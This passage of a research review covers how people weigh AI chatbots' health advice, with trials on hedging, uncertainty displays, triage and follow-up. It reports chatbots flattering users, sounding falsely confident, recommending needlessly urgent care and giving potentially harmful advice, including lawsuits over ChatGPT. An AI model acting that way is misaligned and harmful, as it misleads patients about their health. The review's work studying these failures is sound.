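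A chatbot can also ask for clarification. In the same puzzle, GPT-4.1 did so for 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5.5 for 6.2% and GPT-5 for 16.7%. GPT-5 asked about twice as often on moves that the AI in the original recording had got wrong as on other moves (22% against 11%), so its questions matched those errors better than the hedges did.

### Marking doubt by word, by step or for the whole answer

An AI can also show its uncertainty as a number or a colour. Villavicencio and colleagues compared three such displays with no display at all, using questions much like those of Kim and colleagues, answers from the model GPT-4o mini and 48 people per group:

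- For the whole-answer display, the researchers asked the model for a single uncertainty score and drew it as a bar.
- For the reasoning-step display, they split each answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score.
- For the word-by-word display, they shaded each word red according to how improbable the model had found it.

Marking the AI's doubt word by word raised the share of its answers that people agreed with from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose almost equally for right answers (from 83% to 89%) and wrong ones (from 52% to 57%). Because half of the AI's answers were wrong, this did not improve people's accuracy. If the AI had been right 80% of the time, the same change would have made people's answers about four percentage points more accurate.

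The shading may not have helped them because it was based on each word's probability, which measures how predictable the word was at that point in the sentence. A model can write a false statement entirely in predictable words, and readers may take the lack of red as a sign that the statement is true. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the word-level marks reassured people, although some participants found the marks distracting.

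A diagram marking the AI's doubt at each reasoning step did not change how much people agreed with the AI, but they checked its answers against outside sources less often. They clicked a link for 32% of the answers, compared with 56% without any uncertainty display, and searched the web for 25%, down from 34%. They seem to have treated the diagram as a check in itself, though they still searched more often when the AI was wrong (34%) than when it was right (16%).

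The single score for the whole answer didn't reliably change whether people agreed with the AI or checked its answer. Average accuracy was 65.7% without a display and between 61.7% and 64.8% with one, but none of the differences was reliable.

These results don't show that people would ignore accurate uncertainty scores. The researchers deliberately used the kind of scores that current systems produce, which are often overconfident, rather than selecting accurate ones. One participant complained that the AI's certainty didn't always match the quality of its answers. There was also less over-reliance to reduce, since without a display participants accepted 52% of wrong answers, compared with 67% in Kim and colleagues' earlier experiment. All participants in the later study had a degree, and many said they already knew that AI makes mistakes.

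### How strong a hedge has to be

Small changes in an answer's wording can greatly change how often people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people chose to rely on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% that began "I am certain it's". They relied on 68% of answers that began with a plain "I would answer it's", so "pretty sure" seems to have conveyed more doubt than just answering. The paper's percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences between them mean little.

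Hedges had much weaker effects in the study by Kim and colleagues, where participants still followed about half of the wrong answers that opened with a hedge. Each hedge came at the start of a fluent paragraph with links to sources, which gave people other reasons to believe the answer.

People may not read milder hedges as doubt at all. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people, mostly from Germany, the UK and Switzerland, to rate 15 chatbot replies about common health problems. An AI had written some replies in a confident tone and others in a tentative one. The researchers judged ten of the replies accurate and five inaccurate, without having a clinician check them. The table averages the study's published scores, on a scale from 1 to 7.

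| Type of reply | The chatbot sounds confident | I would follow the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate, confident wording (5 replies) | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Accurate, tentative wording (5 replies) | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| Inaccurate, confident wording (3 replies) | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Inaccurate, tentative wording (2 replies) | 4.1 | 3.7 |

The chatbot's tone made almost no difference to how confident it sounded, while its accuracy made a difference of more than a point. People may have thought it sounded confident when what it said made sense to them.

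One tentative reply to someone with a headache and disturbed vision was, "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration." "Probably" expresses some doubt, but the sentence as a whole is reassuring. Of the five inaccurate replies, people called this one accurate most often (36%).

Participants were also more willing to follow the tentative wrong replies than the confident wrong ones. This fits the idea that a hedge can make a wrong answer more persuasive, perhaps because the adviser seems careful or honest. Some of Kim and colleagues' participants interpreted hedges that way, and one thought the AI was trying to "appear thoughtful".

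But the confident wrong replies in Denecke and Gabarron's study also made wilder claims, such as "Heartburn is never dangerous", so people may have rejected them for their content rather than their tone. The study didn't test the same advice in both tones, and everyone read the replies in the same order. Experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Poelitz and colleagues kept the answer the same and changed only the hedge. In both, people were less likely to accept a wrong answer when it was hedged, which is better evidence that hedges make errors less persuasive.

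People also interpret the same hedge differently depending on what it is about. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how people and language models express doubt, describes an experiment in which people took "possible" to mean a higher chance when it referred to deafness than to insomnia, even though the two were equally common. Speakers often soften bad news, and listeners seem to allow for this. If people read chatbots the same way, "a bleed is possible" could frighten a patient more than the AI's estimate justifies.

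### Why confident advisers persuade

According to the research that *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* reviews, confident speakers persuade at first but lose credibility when others find out they were wrong, and speakers who hedge keep people's trust better. People who expect their mistakes to be found out therefore have a reason to sound certain only when they are, which makes a person's confidence a useful clue to whether they are right.

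Confidence is a less reliable sign of accuracy in a chatbot than in a human expert. The chatbot's designers may want its confidence to match its accuracy, but in any one conversation it can sound certain without risking its reputation, unless the user later learns the right answer. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier studies in which a confident tone increased trust even in wrong answers.

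Whether people learn to distrust an AI that keeps misleading them depends on feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with reasoning questions on subjects such as physics and probability. Each participant answered 30 questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The researchers then measured how much participants trusted it in the fifth.

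When participants saw the correct answer after every conversation, they relied on the always-right AI 67% of the time and on the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they relied on the always-right AI 38% of the time and on the always-wrong one 48% of the time, with no reliable difference between the two, even after four conversations with the always-wrong AI.

Participants tended to rely heavily on the AI from the start, and relied on it less only when they saw evidence of errors. In the last experiment, where they did get feedback, they trusted AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. The human advisers were other participants rather than experts, so this doesn't show that people would trust an AI over a doctor.

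Jones and colleagues didn't vary the AI's tone, so they couldn't test whether people punish a confident error more than a hedged one. Their results do show that people punish only the errors they discover. The same seems to be true for human advisers. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), an adviser's visible mistakes affected people's trust more than how the adviser used AI did.

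People often can't tell from the outcome whether health advice was good. Most headaches go away whatever the person does, so bad advice to take aspirin will usually seem to have worked. Someone with a brain bleed will find out that the advice was wrong, but too late to avoid the harm. An AI that is unsure therefore has to say so when it gives the advice, since people can't count on learning from experience which answers to doubt.

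### When a doctor admits uncertainty

Doctors also have to decide how much uncertainty to express. In *How and why do doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, some said being open about it builds trust, while others worried that patients would doubt their competence. One doctor saw no point in telling a patient that a clear scan might have missed something, because it would only "send them home with worry".

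Patients' reactions are less negative than that doctor might expect. *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?* showed people videos of a doctor who expressed more or less doubt. Some took words such as "likely" and "unlikely" as a sign of honesty, and only a few said the doctor seemed to lack confidence. Some also thought patients who heard about the uncertainty would be more likely to follow advice about when to come back, but others said they would feel able to return even after the video where the doctor expressed less doubt.

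How people react to an adviser's uncertainty may depend on what they already believe about the adviser. A systematic review, *Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care*, includes a study in which male patients were less satisfied when a female doctor expressed uncertainty, but not when a male doctor did. Female patients showed no such difference. This looks like prejudice about who is competent rather than a response to the uncertainty itself, though it is a single study with a small sample. If the finding holds up, people who already think AI is less competent than doctors might judge a chatbot more harshly for expressing uncertainty.

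Doctors who are comfortable with uncertainty get slightly better ratings from patients. In *Association of Self-reported Primary Care Physician Tolerance for Uncertainty*, 86% of patients gave the top overall rating to doctors with a high tolerance for uncertainty, compared with about 82% for other doctors. The researchers measured how the doctors felt about uncertainty rather than what they told patients, so this is only indirect evidence about how patients react to hedging.

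These results are hard to compare with the AI experiments because they measure different things. The research on doctors mostly measures patients' satisfaction or trust, and doesn't record whether they follow right advice more often than wrong advice. Doctors also tend to express doubt as part of a plan, such as a test or a return visit if the pain gets worse. The AI hedges that Kim and colleagues tested came with only a yes-or-no answer and some links. To find out whether people respond differently to a doctor's doubt and an AI's, researchers would need to give both advisers the same hedge, advice and next step, and make some of the advice wrong.

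## People using chatbots to decide how urgently to seek care

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers prepared the advice beforehand, so everyone in a group saw the same text. At home, a chatbot's advice depends on what the user types. Users have to describe their symptoms, answer any follow-up questions and pick out the important part of a long reply before they can decide how much weight to give the advice.

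In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this whole process with 1,298 UK adults. The two headache conversations that Andrew Bean, an Oxford researcher, described to NPR appear to come from this trial. Participants were asked to triage, which means deciding how urgently a person needs care and where. Researchers call the chosen option the disposition.

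### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised each one until they all agreed on which of five options was right: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider in each case. The scenarios included unnecessary details about the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to work out what mattered.

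Participants imagined that they were the patient, decided how urgently to seek care and named every condition they thought relevant. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three chatbots (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before answering) or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each group produced 600 responses.

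The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the three models, with no user involved.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot names one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User lists one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
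| User picks the right disposition | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

### Where the right answer gets lost

On average, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the full scenario, but only about 69% of the time in conversations with users. Users then listed a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time. The rate therefore fell by about 26 percentage points before the chatbot gave its advice, and by at least another 34 afterwards. Even if all of those users had learned of the condition from the chatbot, users would have listed one in only about half of the conversations where the chatbot mentioned one.

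Missing symptoms may not explain all of the first loss. The researchers asked the models directly for relevant conditions, while a user might have asked only what to do.

The second loss seems to come largely from users' difficulty in choosing between the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' lists. Users' final answers contained an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on the lists, only slightly better than if users had picked from the suggestions at random.

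Over 100 conversations, those averages come to about 75 relevant suggestions and 146 others. If users took all their answers from the chatbot, they kept about 51 of the relevant suggestions (68%) and 82 of the others (56%). Some answers must have come from users' own knowledge, so this is a rough estimate, but it suggests they were not very selective.

Good advice can therefore fail because the conversation never produces it, because the user doesn't recognise it among other suggestions, or because the user recognises it and doesn't follow it. Only the last two concern how people weigh advice. Someone who stays at home because a crucial symptom never came up in the conversation may have given the chatbot's advice full weight. The trial can't show whether participants failed to recognise good advice or recognised it and didn't follow it, because they didn't give their own answer before talking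 to the chatbot.

### Choosing a level of care

Across all four groups, participants chose the right level of care 43.0% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing. None of the chatbot groups differed reliably from the control group. The scoring was strict, since someone who chose the emergency department when the doctors had chosen an ambulance got no credit. But people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

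The chatbots weren't especially good at this part of the task either. Given the full scenario, they picked the right disposition 56.3% of the time on average, so a user who described the case perfectly and copied the chatbot's answer would still have been wrong more than four times in ten. Users of Llama 3 had little to gain from following it more closely, because the model alone was not reliably better than they were.

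The control group's odds of listing a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of chatbot users, which implies that the control group listed one at most about 48% of the time. They were also more likely to name the serious "red flag" conditions. But they did not choose better care, so naming a condition seems to be of limited help in deciding what to do about it.

On their project's website, Bean and colleagues write that "people are better off using online searches or their own judgment". The trial supports this for naming conditions, but it found no such advantage in choosing care, which matters more to a patient. The NHS website was also a strong alternative to chatbots, and people in countries without an equivalent might do worse on their own.

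Despite these results, participants who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend AI to friends or family for medical purposes.

### What went wrong in the conversations

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of chatbot and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the chatbot asked. One user in the gallstones scenario never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, any of which might have pointed to gallstones.

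Several users mainly asked closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?" A chatbot can answer that question correctly without mentioning a more serious possibility.

The chatbots also made mistakes. In two conversations, they gave a correct answer first, then added wrong ones after the user supplied more detail. In two others, they focused on a single term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One chatbot recommended an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

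Both users in the headache conversations told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only the user it sent to emergency care also said that the headache had come on suddenly. Speaking to NPR, Bean emphasised how the user described the severity of the pain, but the paper points to its timing. The nurse in the earlier example asked about the timing. A bad headache with a stiff neck was reason enough for GPT-4o to ask too.

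The missing detail may not fully explain the difference, because chatbots can also respond differently to identical messages. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) gave 22 ChatGPT models the same 45 cases ten times each. GPT-5 was right on some attempts and wrong on others in 42% of cases, according to HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System*. GPT-4o recognised both emergencies every time, so chance is a less likely explanation for the headache example, though the test included only two emergencies.

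The transcripts and participants' comments also give some clues about how people weighed the chatbots' advice. Two users seem to have judged the chatbot as they would a person, and one said "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another held back a detail to use later as a test of the chatbot's suggestions. In a conversation about pain from a kidney stone, Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms at first, but the user steered it to the right conclusion. Some laypeople can catch a chatbot's errors, but 30 conversations are too few to estimate how many.

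### Why simulated patients don't show the problem

Developers often test medical chatbots with a second AI model playing the patient, which is cheaper and safer than recruiting people. Bean and colleagues did this with their own scenarios, using GPT-4o to play the participants in 300 conversations. The simulated participants chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the human results.

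The simulated participants and real users also struggled with different scenarios. The simulated participants' success at naming conditions in a scenario was unrelated to real users' success in the same one, and their success at choosing care was only weakly related. A developer who used the simulation to find the scenarios where people most needed help would have picked the wrong ones.

Scores on licensing-exam questions were no better at predicting how well people would do when using the models. The models often scored above 80% on questions about the same conditions, even for scenarios where fewer than 20% of users gave the right answer. Both results are reasons to be cautious about MAI-DxO's scores, which also came from tests without real patients.

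### When people only have to read the result

*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier German trial in which 600 people each read one of 27 descriptions by real patients who had been deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, an ordinary doctor's visit and self-care, then chose again after seeing a results screen from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom checker (an app that suggests possible causes of symptoms and where to seek care). They didn't converse with either tool. The researchers had entered the symptoms themselves, so participants couldn't make the advice worse by leaving something out.

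The table shows how often people chose the right level of care.

| Type of case | Before Ada | After Ada | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All cases | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Emergency | 63.6% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 90.9% |
| Needs a doctor, but not an emergency | 82.8% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Self-care is enough | 13.1% | 36.9% | 16.3% | 8.1% |

Ada raised overall accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, mostly because more people recognised when they could look after themselves. In an earlier test, Ada was right on 19 of the 27 cases (70%). If it was equally accurate in this study, participants improved by about two-thirds as much as they would have by always following its advice.

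ChatGPT made no difference overall. After reading its answer, 13% of people chose more urgent care and 4% chose less urgent care. The shift toward more urgent care may have helped in emergencies, but judging from the percentages, probably only about 22 people in each group read an emergency case, and neither group's improvement was reliable. Among people who needed only self-care, the share who chose it fell by half.

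The effect of cautious advice depends on the mistakes people make without it. In the Oxford trial, people tended to choose care that wasn't urgent enough, so advice to go to a hospital could have helped. The German participants were already sending most self-care patients to a doctor, and cautious advice made their choices worse.

ChatGPT didn't help participants in its arm, even though it had the patient's full description and they only had to read one answer. This also suggests that a better conversation wouldn't be enough without good advice on urgency.

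The result doesn't show that symptom checkers are generally better than chatbots. Kopka and colleagues chose Ada because it was among the best in earlier tests, and in a systematic review, *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (2025), symptom checkers' triage accuracy ranged from about 12% to about 90%. The trial took place in March 2024, so its ChatGPT results are weak evidence about current models.

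Kopka and colleagues also interviewed 24 people who used one of the two tools themselves and described their thoughts as they went. Participants readily accepted advice that matched their own experience and tended to disregard answers that seemed generic. When the advice strongly contradicted their own view, some chose more urgent care rather than work out which was right. One participant had been fairly sure the problem wasn't urgent but became confused when ChatGPT listed the worst possibilities first.

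Checking advice against one's own experience works badly when the first guess is wrong. The man who thought his headache was a migraine would have found "tension headache" easy to accept because it fitted what he already believed. Seeing a doctor after getting conflicting advice is safer, though it sends some people with minor problems to clinics or emergency departments.

### A larger trial in China

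A trial with 6,360 participants in mainland China was the only one of the three randomised trials that both recorded people's answers before they used a chatbot and let them converse with it freely. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* (NCT07250516) gives the sponsor's description of the design. Each participant read one of 48 short cases, listed up to three possible causes and chose between immediate care, a doctor within a day, a doctor within a week and managing at home. They then used either the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek or a search engine, and answered again.

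This design can show how often people abandon a right answer as well as how often they correct a wrong one. The researchers also tested four AI models and 33 experienced general physicians on the same cases, so they can compare people using a chatbot with the chatbot alone and with doctors.

One of the trial's exclusion rules could favour the chatbot. The researchers excluded people who took under 360 seconds with DeepSeek or under 180 seconds with the search engine. If careless participants tend to finish quickly, the stricter limit would remove more of them from the DeepSeek group. The limits may differ because chatting takes longer than searching, but a fair analysis would check whether the results hold without this rule.

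A registry record from Huazhong University of Science and Technology gives 1 July 2025 as the study's completion date. The university does not seem to have published results yet.

### Newer models and better questions

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three of their chatbots are now several generations old. Newer models are much better at diagnosis, but not always better at judging urgency. In Kopka and colleagues' test of 22 ChatGPT models, which ended in January 2026, accuracy did not rise steadily with newer releases. The most accurate was o1-mini, an older model, at 74%. The published error counts imply that GPT-5.2 with reasoning was right only 52% of the time, and that it recommended care that was too urgent in all but one of its 217 errors. OpenAI has released stronger models since then.

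Changing a model's instructions can make its advice slightly more accurate. Kopka and Feufel, in *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, told ten ChatGPT models to reason as experienced people do when they recognise a familiar situation and mentally test a plan. Overall accuracy rose from 63.3% to 67.6%, and accuracy on self-care cases rose from 13.4% to 29.8%. The tests used complete written cases and no human users, so they don't measure how well a model finds out what is wrong with someone.

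Better questioning might make more difference to that. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) studied 13,917 people in the US who described their real symptoms through the Fitbit app. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. In one version, the user led the conversation, as with most consumer chatbots. The other four asked for more information before reaching a final list of possible diagnoses. Two of these covered the standard questions doctors learn, such as when the symptoms started and what makes them worse, and the other two let the model choose what to ask.

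All four interviewing versions were more accurate than the user-led one. The chatbot's top five diagnoses included the one the participant reported receiving from a clinician in 77.5% of cases when it asked the standard questions and 72.1% when it chose its own, a difference that could be due to chance. Breda and colleagues report an average advantage of 27.57% over user-led conversations. The user-led version was right about 59% of the time if that figure is a relative increase, or about 47% if it means percentage points. Either way, the improvement was large, and it came from changing only the chatbot's instructions.

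The chatbot's lists were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations, although the clinicians couldn't ask questions of their own. These accuracy figures come from 517 people whose conversations a panel of clinicians reviewed, out of the 1,228 who reported a clinician's diagnosis. About 40,000 people enrolled, but roughly two-thirds never completed a conversation, so the results apply to people willing to finish one.

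Other research supports having chatbots ask more questions. *MedClarify* (2026) describes an AI agent that chooses follow-up questions to narrow down possible diagnoses. On incomplete cases, it was up to about 27 percentage points more accurate than a model that answered straight away. The American Academy of Family Physicians argues in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026) that chatbots need to become much better at asking about details that patients don't know are relevant. According to Advisory Board (2026), when ChatGPT Health was tested without human users, OpenAI responded that the product is designed for people to add context through follow-up questions. But the Oxford transcripts suggest that many users won't add the right details unless the chatbot asks for them.

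In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 130 people discuss their own health questions with an ordinary chatbot and one that Google had trained to ask for context, in random order. People rated the questioning chatbot as more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to them. Companies might have expected the questions to annoy users, especially since people tend to rate complete-looking answers highly. The questioning chatbot showed its best answer so far in a separate panel, so users didn't have to wait until the end for information. In earlier interviews, people valued the questions even when they delayed the answer by several turns. Sayres and colleagues measured only opinions, not whether people ended up with more accurate beliefs or better plans.

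Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* describes a study in which 98 patients at a Boston clinic talked to a history-taking chatbot up to five days before their appointments. The chatbot's suggestions matched the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases. Every patient had already decided to see a doctor, so the study couldn't test whether the chatbot would have sent the right people to one.

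The Oxford results give a rough idea of how much could be gained from better questioning alone. The table compares this with what could be gained if users recognised and kept more of the chatbot's relevant suggestions.

| | Chatbot names a relevant condition | User lists one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oxford trial | 69% | under 34.5% |
| Perfect questioning, users keep the same share | 95% | under 48% |
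| Same questioning, users always keep a relevant condition | 69% | at least 69% |

Even with perfect questioning, chatbot users would only do about as well as the control group, because they would still leave out at least half of the relevant conditions the chatbot named. The real benefit could be greater if detailed questions led to more specific advice, which Kopka and colleagues' interviewees found easier to trust. The calculation also covers only naming conditions, since Bean and colleagues didn't report how often the chatbots recommended the right level of care during the conversations. SymptomAI users face a similar difficulty, because they get a list of possible diagnoses and still have to decide which one to act on.

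## How many people act on a chatbot's advice weeks later

In the triage experiments, participants only imagined being ill, and the task ended once they chose a level of care. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues had people discuss their own problems with a chatbot and asked them two to three weeks later what they had done about its advice. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, ran the trial.

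### Nine kinds of conversation

In a July 2025 study, researchers asked 2,302 UK adults to choose health, career or relationships as a topic. Those who chose health answered 16 questions, such as whether they often slept badly, wanted to lose weight or had any unexplained pain. They then discussed one issue with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The researchers told all participants that the adviser was an AI and to treat its advice with caution.

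Eight groups received personal advice. They covered every combination of three differences in what the researchers gave the model:

- Safety: some models had only a brief instruction to keep the user safe. Others had a long list of rules, which included giving evidence-based advice, checking for reasons it might be unsuitable and referring the user to an expert when necessary.
- Actionable advice: some models could give any kind of advice, as a good friend might. Others had to suggest specific steps, such as a habit to build.
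- Personal information: some models received the participant's demographic details and questionnaire scores. The others didn't, although the published prompts show that they still received the participant's answer about the issue under discussion.

A ninth group served as the control and talked to GPT-4o about a hobby or interest. The researchers gave the model no instructions about advice. About 95% of participants returned for the follow-up, with no sign that dropout differed between groups.

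### How many said they followed the advice

| Participants | Said they had followed the advice |
| --- | --- |
| All eight advice groups | 75.6% |
| Control group (hobbies) | 59.5% |
| Discussed health | 73.0% |
| Discussed relationships | 70.5% |
| Discussed careers | 64.8% |
| Model had personal information | 77.7% |
| Model had no personal information | 73.6% |
| Had the most severe problems | 62% |

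People who discussed health were more likely to follow the advice than those who discussed careers, but the other differences between topics weren't reliable. Luettgau and colleagues don't explain why all three topic rates are below the overall 75.6%. They may have counted people differently in the two analyses, so it's safer to compare the topics with one another than with the overall figure.

The safety rules had no reliable effect on how many people followed the advice. Neither did the instruction to be specific, although it made the chatbot's messages about 40 words longer on average.

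People with moderately severe problems were the most likely to follow the advice, and those with very severe problems were the least likely. Luettgau and colleagues also used an AI to rate the stakes of the main recommendation in each conversation, based on how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take. People followed high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time, and the rate didn't reliably fall as the stakes rose. The researchers conclude that people don't adjust how much they rely on AI according to the possible consequences.

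The data don't fully support that conclusion. The estimated effect of higher stakes was negative, and its 95% interval only just included zero, so people may well have been a little more careful with high-stakes advice. Potentially harmful messages were also no more common when the stakes were high, so participants had no more bad advice to guard against, though they couldn't have known that.

### What people may mean by "followed"

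In the control group, 59.5% of participants said they had followed the chatbot's advice, even though they had talked with it about hobbies and it had no instruction to advise them. This is the best clue to how loosely people use the word "followed". Someone who likes baking might mention sourdough, hear that they should try a longer rise, and bake a loaf the next weekend as they would have done anyway.

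The hobby conversations contained about 0.4 pieces of advice per exchange, so they don't show what people would report if they had received none. The personal conversations contained much more advice, which gave participants more chances to act on some of it. The 16-point gap between the groups therefore doesn't measure how much the personal advice changed what people did.

That matters because the answer was a single yes or no for a whole conversation. Suppose a chatbot makes ten suggestions and a person has a 13% chance of acting on each one, independently of the others. The chance that they act on at least one is

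1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 75%

which is almost exactly the rate in the trial. A person who ignored nine suggestions and went to bed earlier could truthfully answer yes. At the other extreme, someone could have followed a detailed plan every day. The trial's main figure doesn't distinguish between them.

People may also misremember what they did, or give the answer they think the researchers want. At the end of the first session, participants rated how likely they were to follow the advice, and those who gave higher ratings were more likely to report following it later. This could mean that people did what they planned, or that some of them wanted to seem consistent.

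Even so, the result is more informative than the ratings in the source-label experiments, where people said only how willing they would be to follow advice. A better trial could use two recommendations that experts considered equally good, such as a morning or evening walk for someone who sleeps badly. The chatbot would recommend one at random, and a step counter would record when people walked. Any difference between the groups would come from the advice.

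### Who followed it, and which advice

Younger people, religious believers and people with more experience with chatbots were more likely to say they had followed the advice. So were people who found it surprising. This seems to conflict with the experiment by Landrum and colleagues, in which people rated counterintuitive advice lower. But "surprising" could mean that the advice was new to someone rather than contrary to what they believed, and a suggestion they had never considered may be more useful than one they had already tried.

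The researchers also looked for sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to please users at the expense of being accurate or helpful. Overall sycophancy wasn't reliably related to whether people followed the advice. In a later exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow it when the chatbot flattered them or seemed to seek their approval. All these results are correlations. Someone eager to change might write more warmly, get warmer replies and be more likely to act whatever the chatbot wrote.

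### Whether personal information makes advice more persuasive

The trial randomly assigned whether the chatbot received personal information, so it gives better evidence about the effect of that information. The information raised the share of people who followed the advice by about 4 percentage points, or roughly one extra person in 25. The 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 8 points, so the true effect could be tiny. The comparison was also narrow, since both versions of the chatbot had information about the participant's problem. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that commercial chatbots, which may draw on dozens of past conversations, could have a larger effect.

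A longer experiment at Google DeepMind gives only partial support for that idea. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. One version of the chatbot used a profile based on a survey the participant had completed, another used summaries of earlier conversations, and a third used neither.

After the first day, people were less inclined to take advice from the two personalised versions than from the third (d = −0.41 for the profile and −0.35 for the summaries). The version that used summaries had no earlier conversations to draw on that day, so its instructions to personalise probably put people off, rather than anything it knew about them. People became more receptive to all three versions over the five days, with the fastest increase among those whose chatbot had a profile. Familiarity with the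 chatbot may therefore matter at least as much as personal information.

Akbulut and colleagues also tested whether personalisation made people less critical. On the last day, participants thought of unusual uses for a household object, and some of the AI's suggestions were impossible. People who had used the personalised versions didn't accept reliably more of the impossible ideas. Those whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations did accept slightly more of the plausible ones (d = 0.17). That looks like appropriate reliance, but the result was exploratory and came from a task unrelated to health.

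After five days, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert on the subject. In two of the three groups, they had also become less comfortable asking other people. Every group had used a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether the chatbot caused that change.

### How the researchers screened for harmful advice

Before the trial, clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors helped write standards for harmful advice and graded thousands of examples from 0 (safe) to 4 (severely harmful). The researchers used the grades to train a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, as a filter. The filter checked each of GPT-4o's messages before the participant saw it, and GPT-4o had to replace any message that was flagged.

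Afterwards, the researchers read the flagged messages and judged that 0.09% of everything GPT-4o wrote was potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants (just under 1%) would have seen at least one such message. The safety rules made no reliable difference to this rate, but with so few cases the trial could easily have missed a real difference.

The true rate could be higher, because the researchers reviewed only what the filter flagged. The filter was 96% accurate in tests, but those tests compared clearly safe advice with clearly harmful advice and left out the middle grade. The experts often gave different grades, and the researchers removed the examples where the grades differed most. The screening is least informative about advice that is slightly wrong for a particular person, which is the hardest kind to detect.

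A rate of 1% would also affect many people if it held outside the trial. OpenAI says more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, so about 400,000 people a day would see a potentially harmful message. This estimate is very rough because current models differ from GPT-4o and most people don't talk to a chatbot about their health for 20 minutes at a time.

A trial of single conversations with members of the general public is also unlikely to reveal rare disasters. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) describes two lawsuits against OpenAI. In one, a Florida man alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from getting treatment and that he nearly died of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. In the other, the family of a Seattle woman with epilepsy alleges that she died after tapering off her medication on dangerous advice from the chatbot. These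 allegations don't show how often such cases occur, but they involve much more serious decisions than most of those in the trial.

### Whether this was over-reliance

Experts would call very little of the advice in the trial harmful, so the fact that 75.6% of participants followed it isn't evidence that they relied on it too much. If the advice was good, the roughly one quarter who didn't follow it may have made the larger mistake.

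But people might have followed bad advice just as often. The table shows what would happen to 100 people if 75.6% of them followed their chatbot's advice regardless of its quality.

| People who get sound advice | Follow sound advice | Follow unsound advice | Don't follow sound advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99 | 75 | 1 | 24 |
| 80 | 60 | 15 | 20 |
| 65 | 49 | 26 | 16 |

The last row uses GPT-4o's accuracy in choosing a level of care when given the full scenarios from the Oxford trial. People follow advice equally readily in the first and last rows, but doing so causes almost no harm in the first and misleads a quarter of them in the last. Luettgau and colleagues couldn't test whether people would reject bad advice, because deliberately giving people bad advice about their own lives would be unethical.

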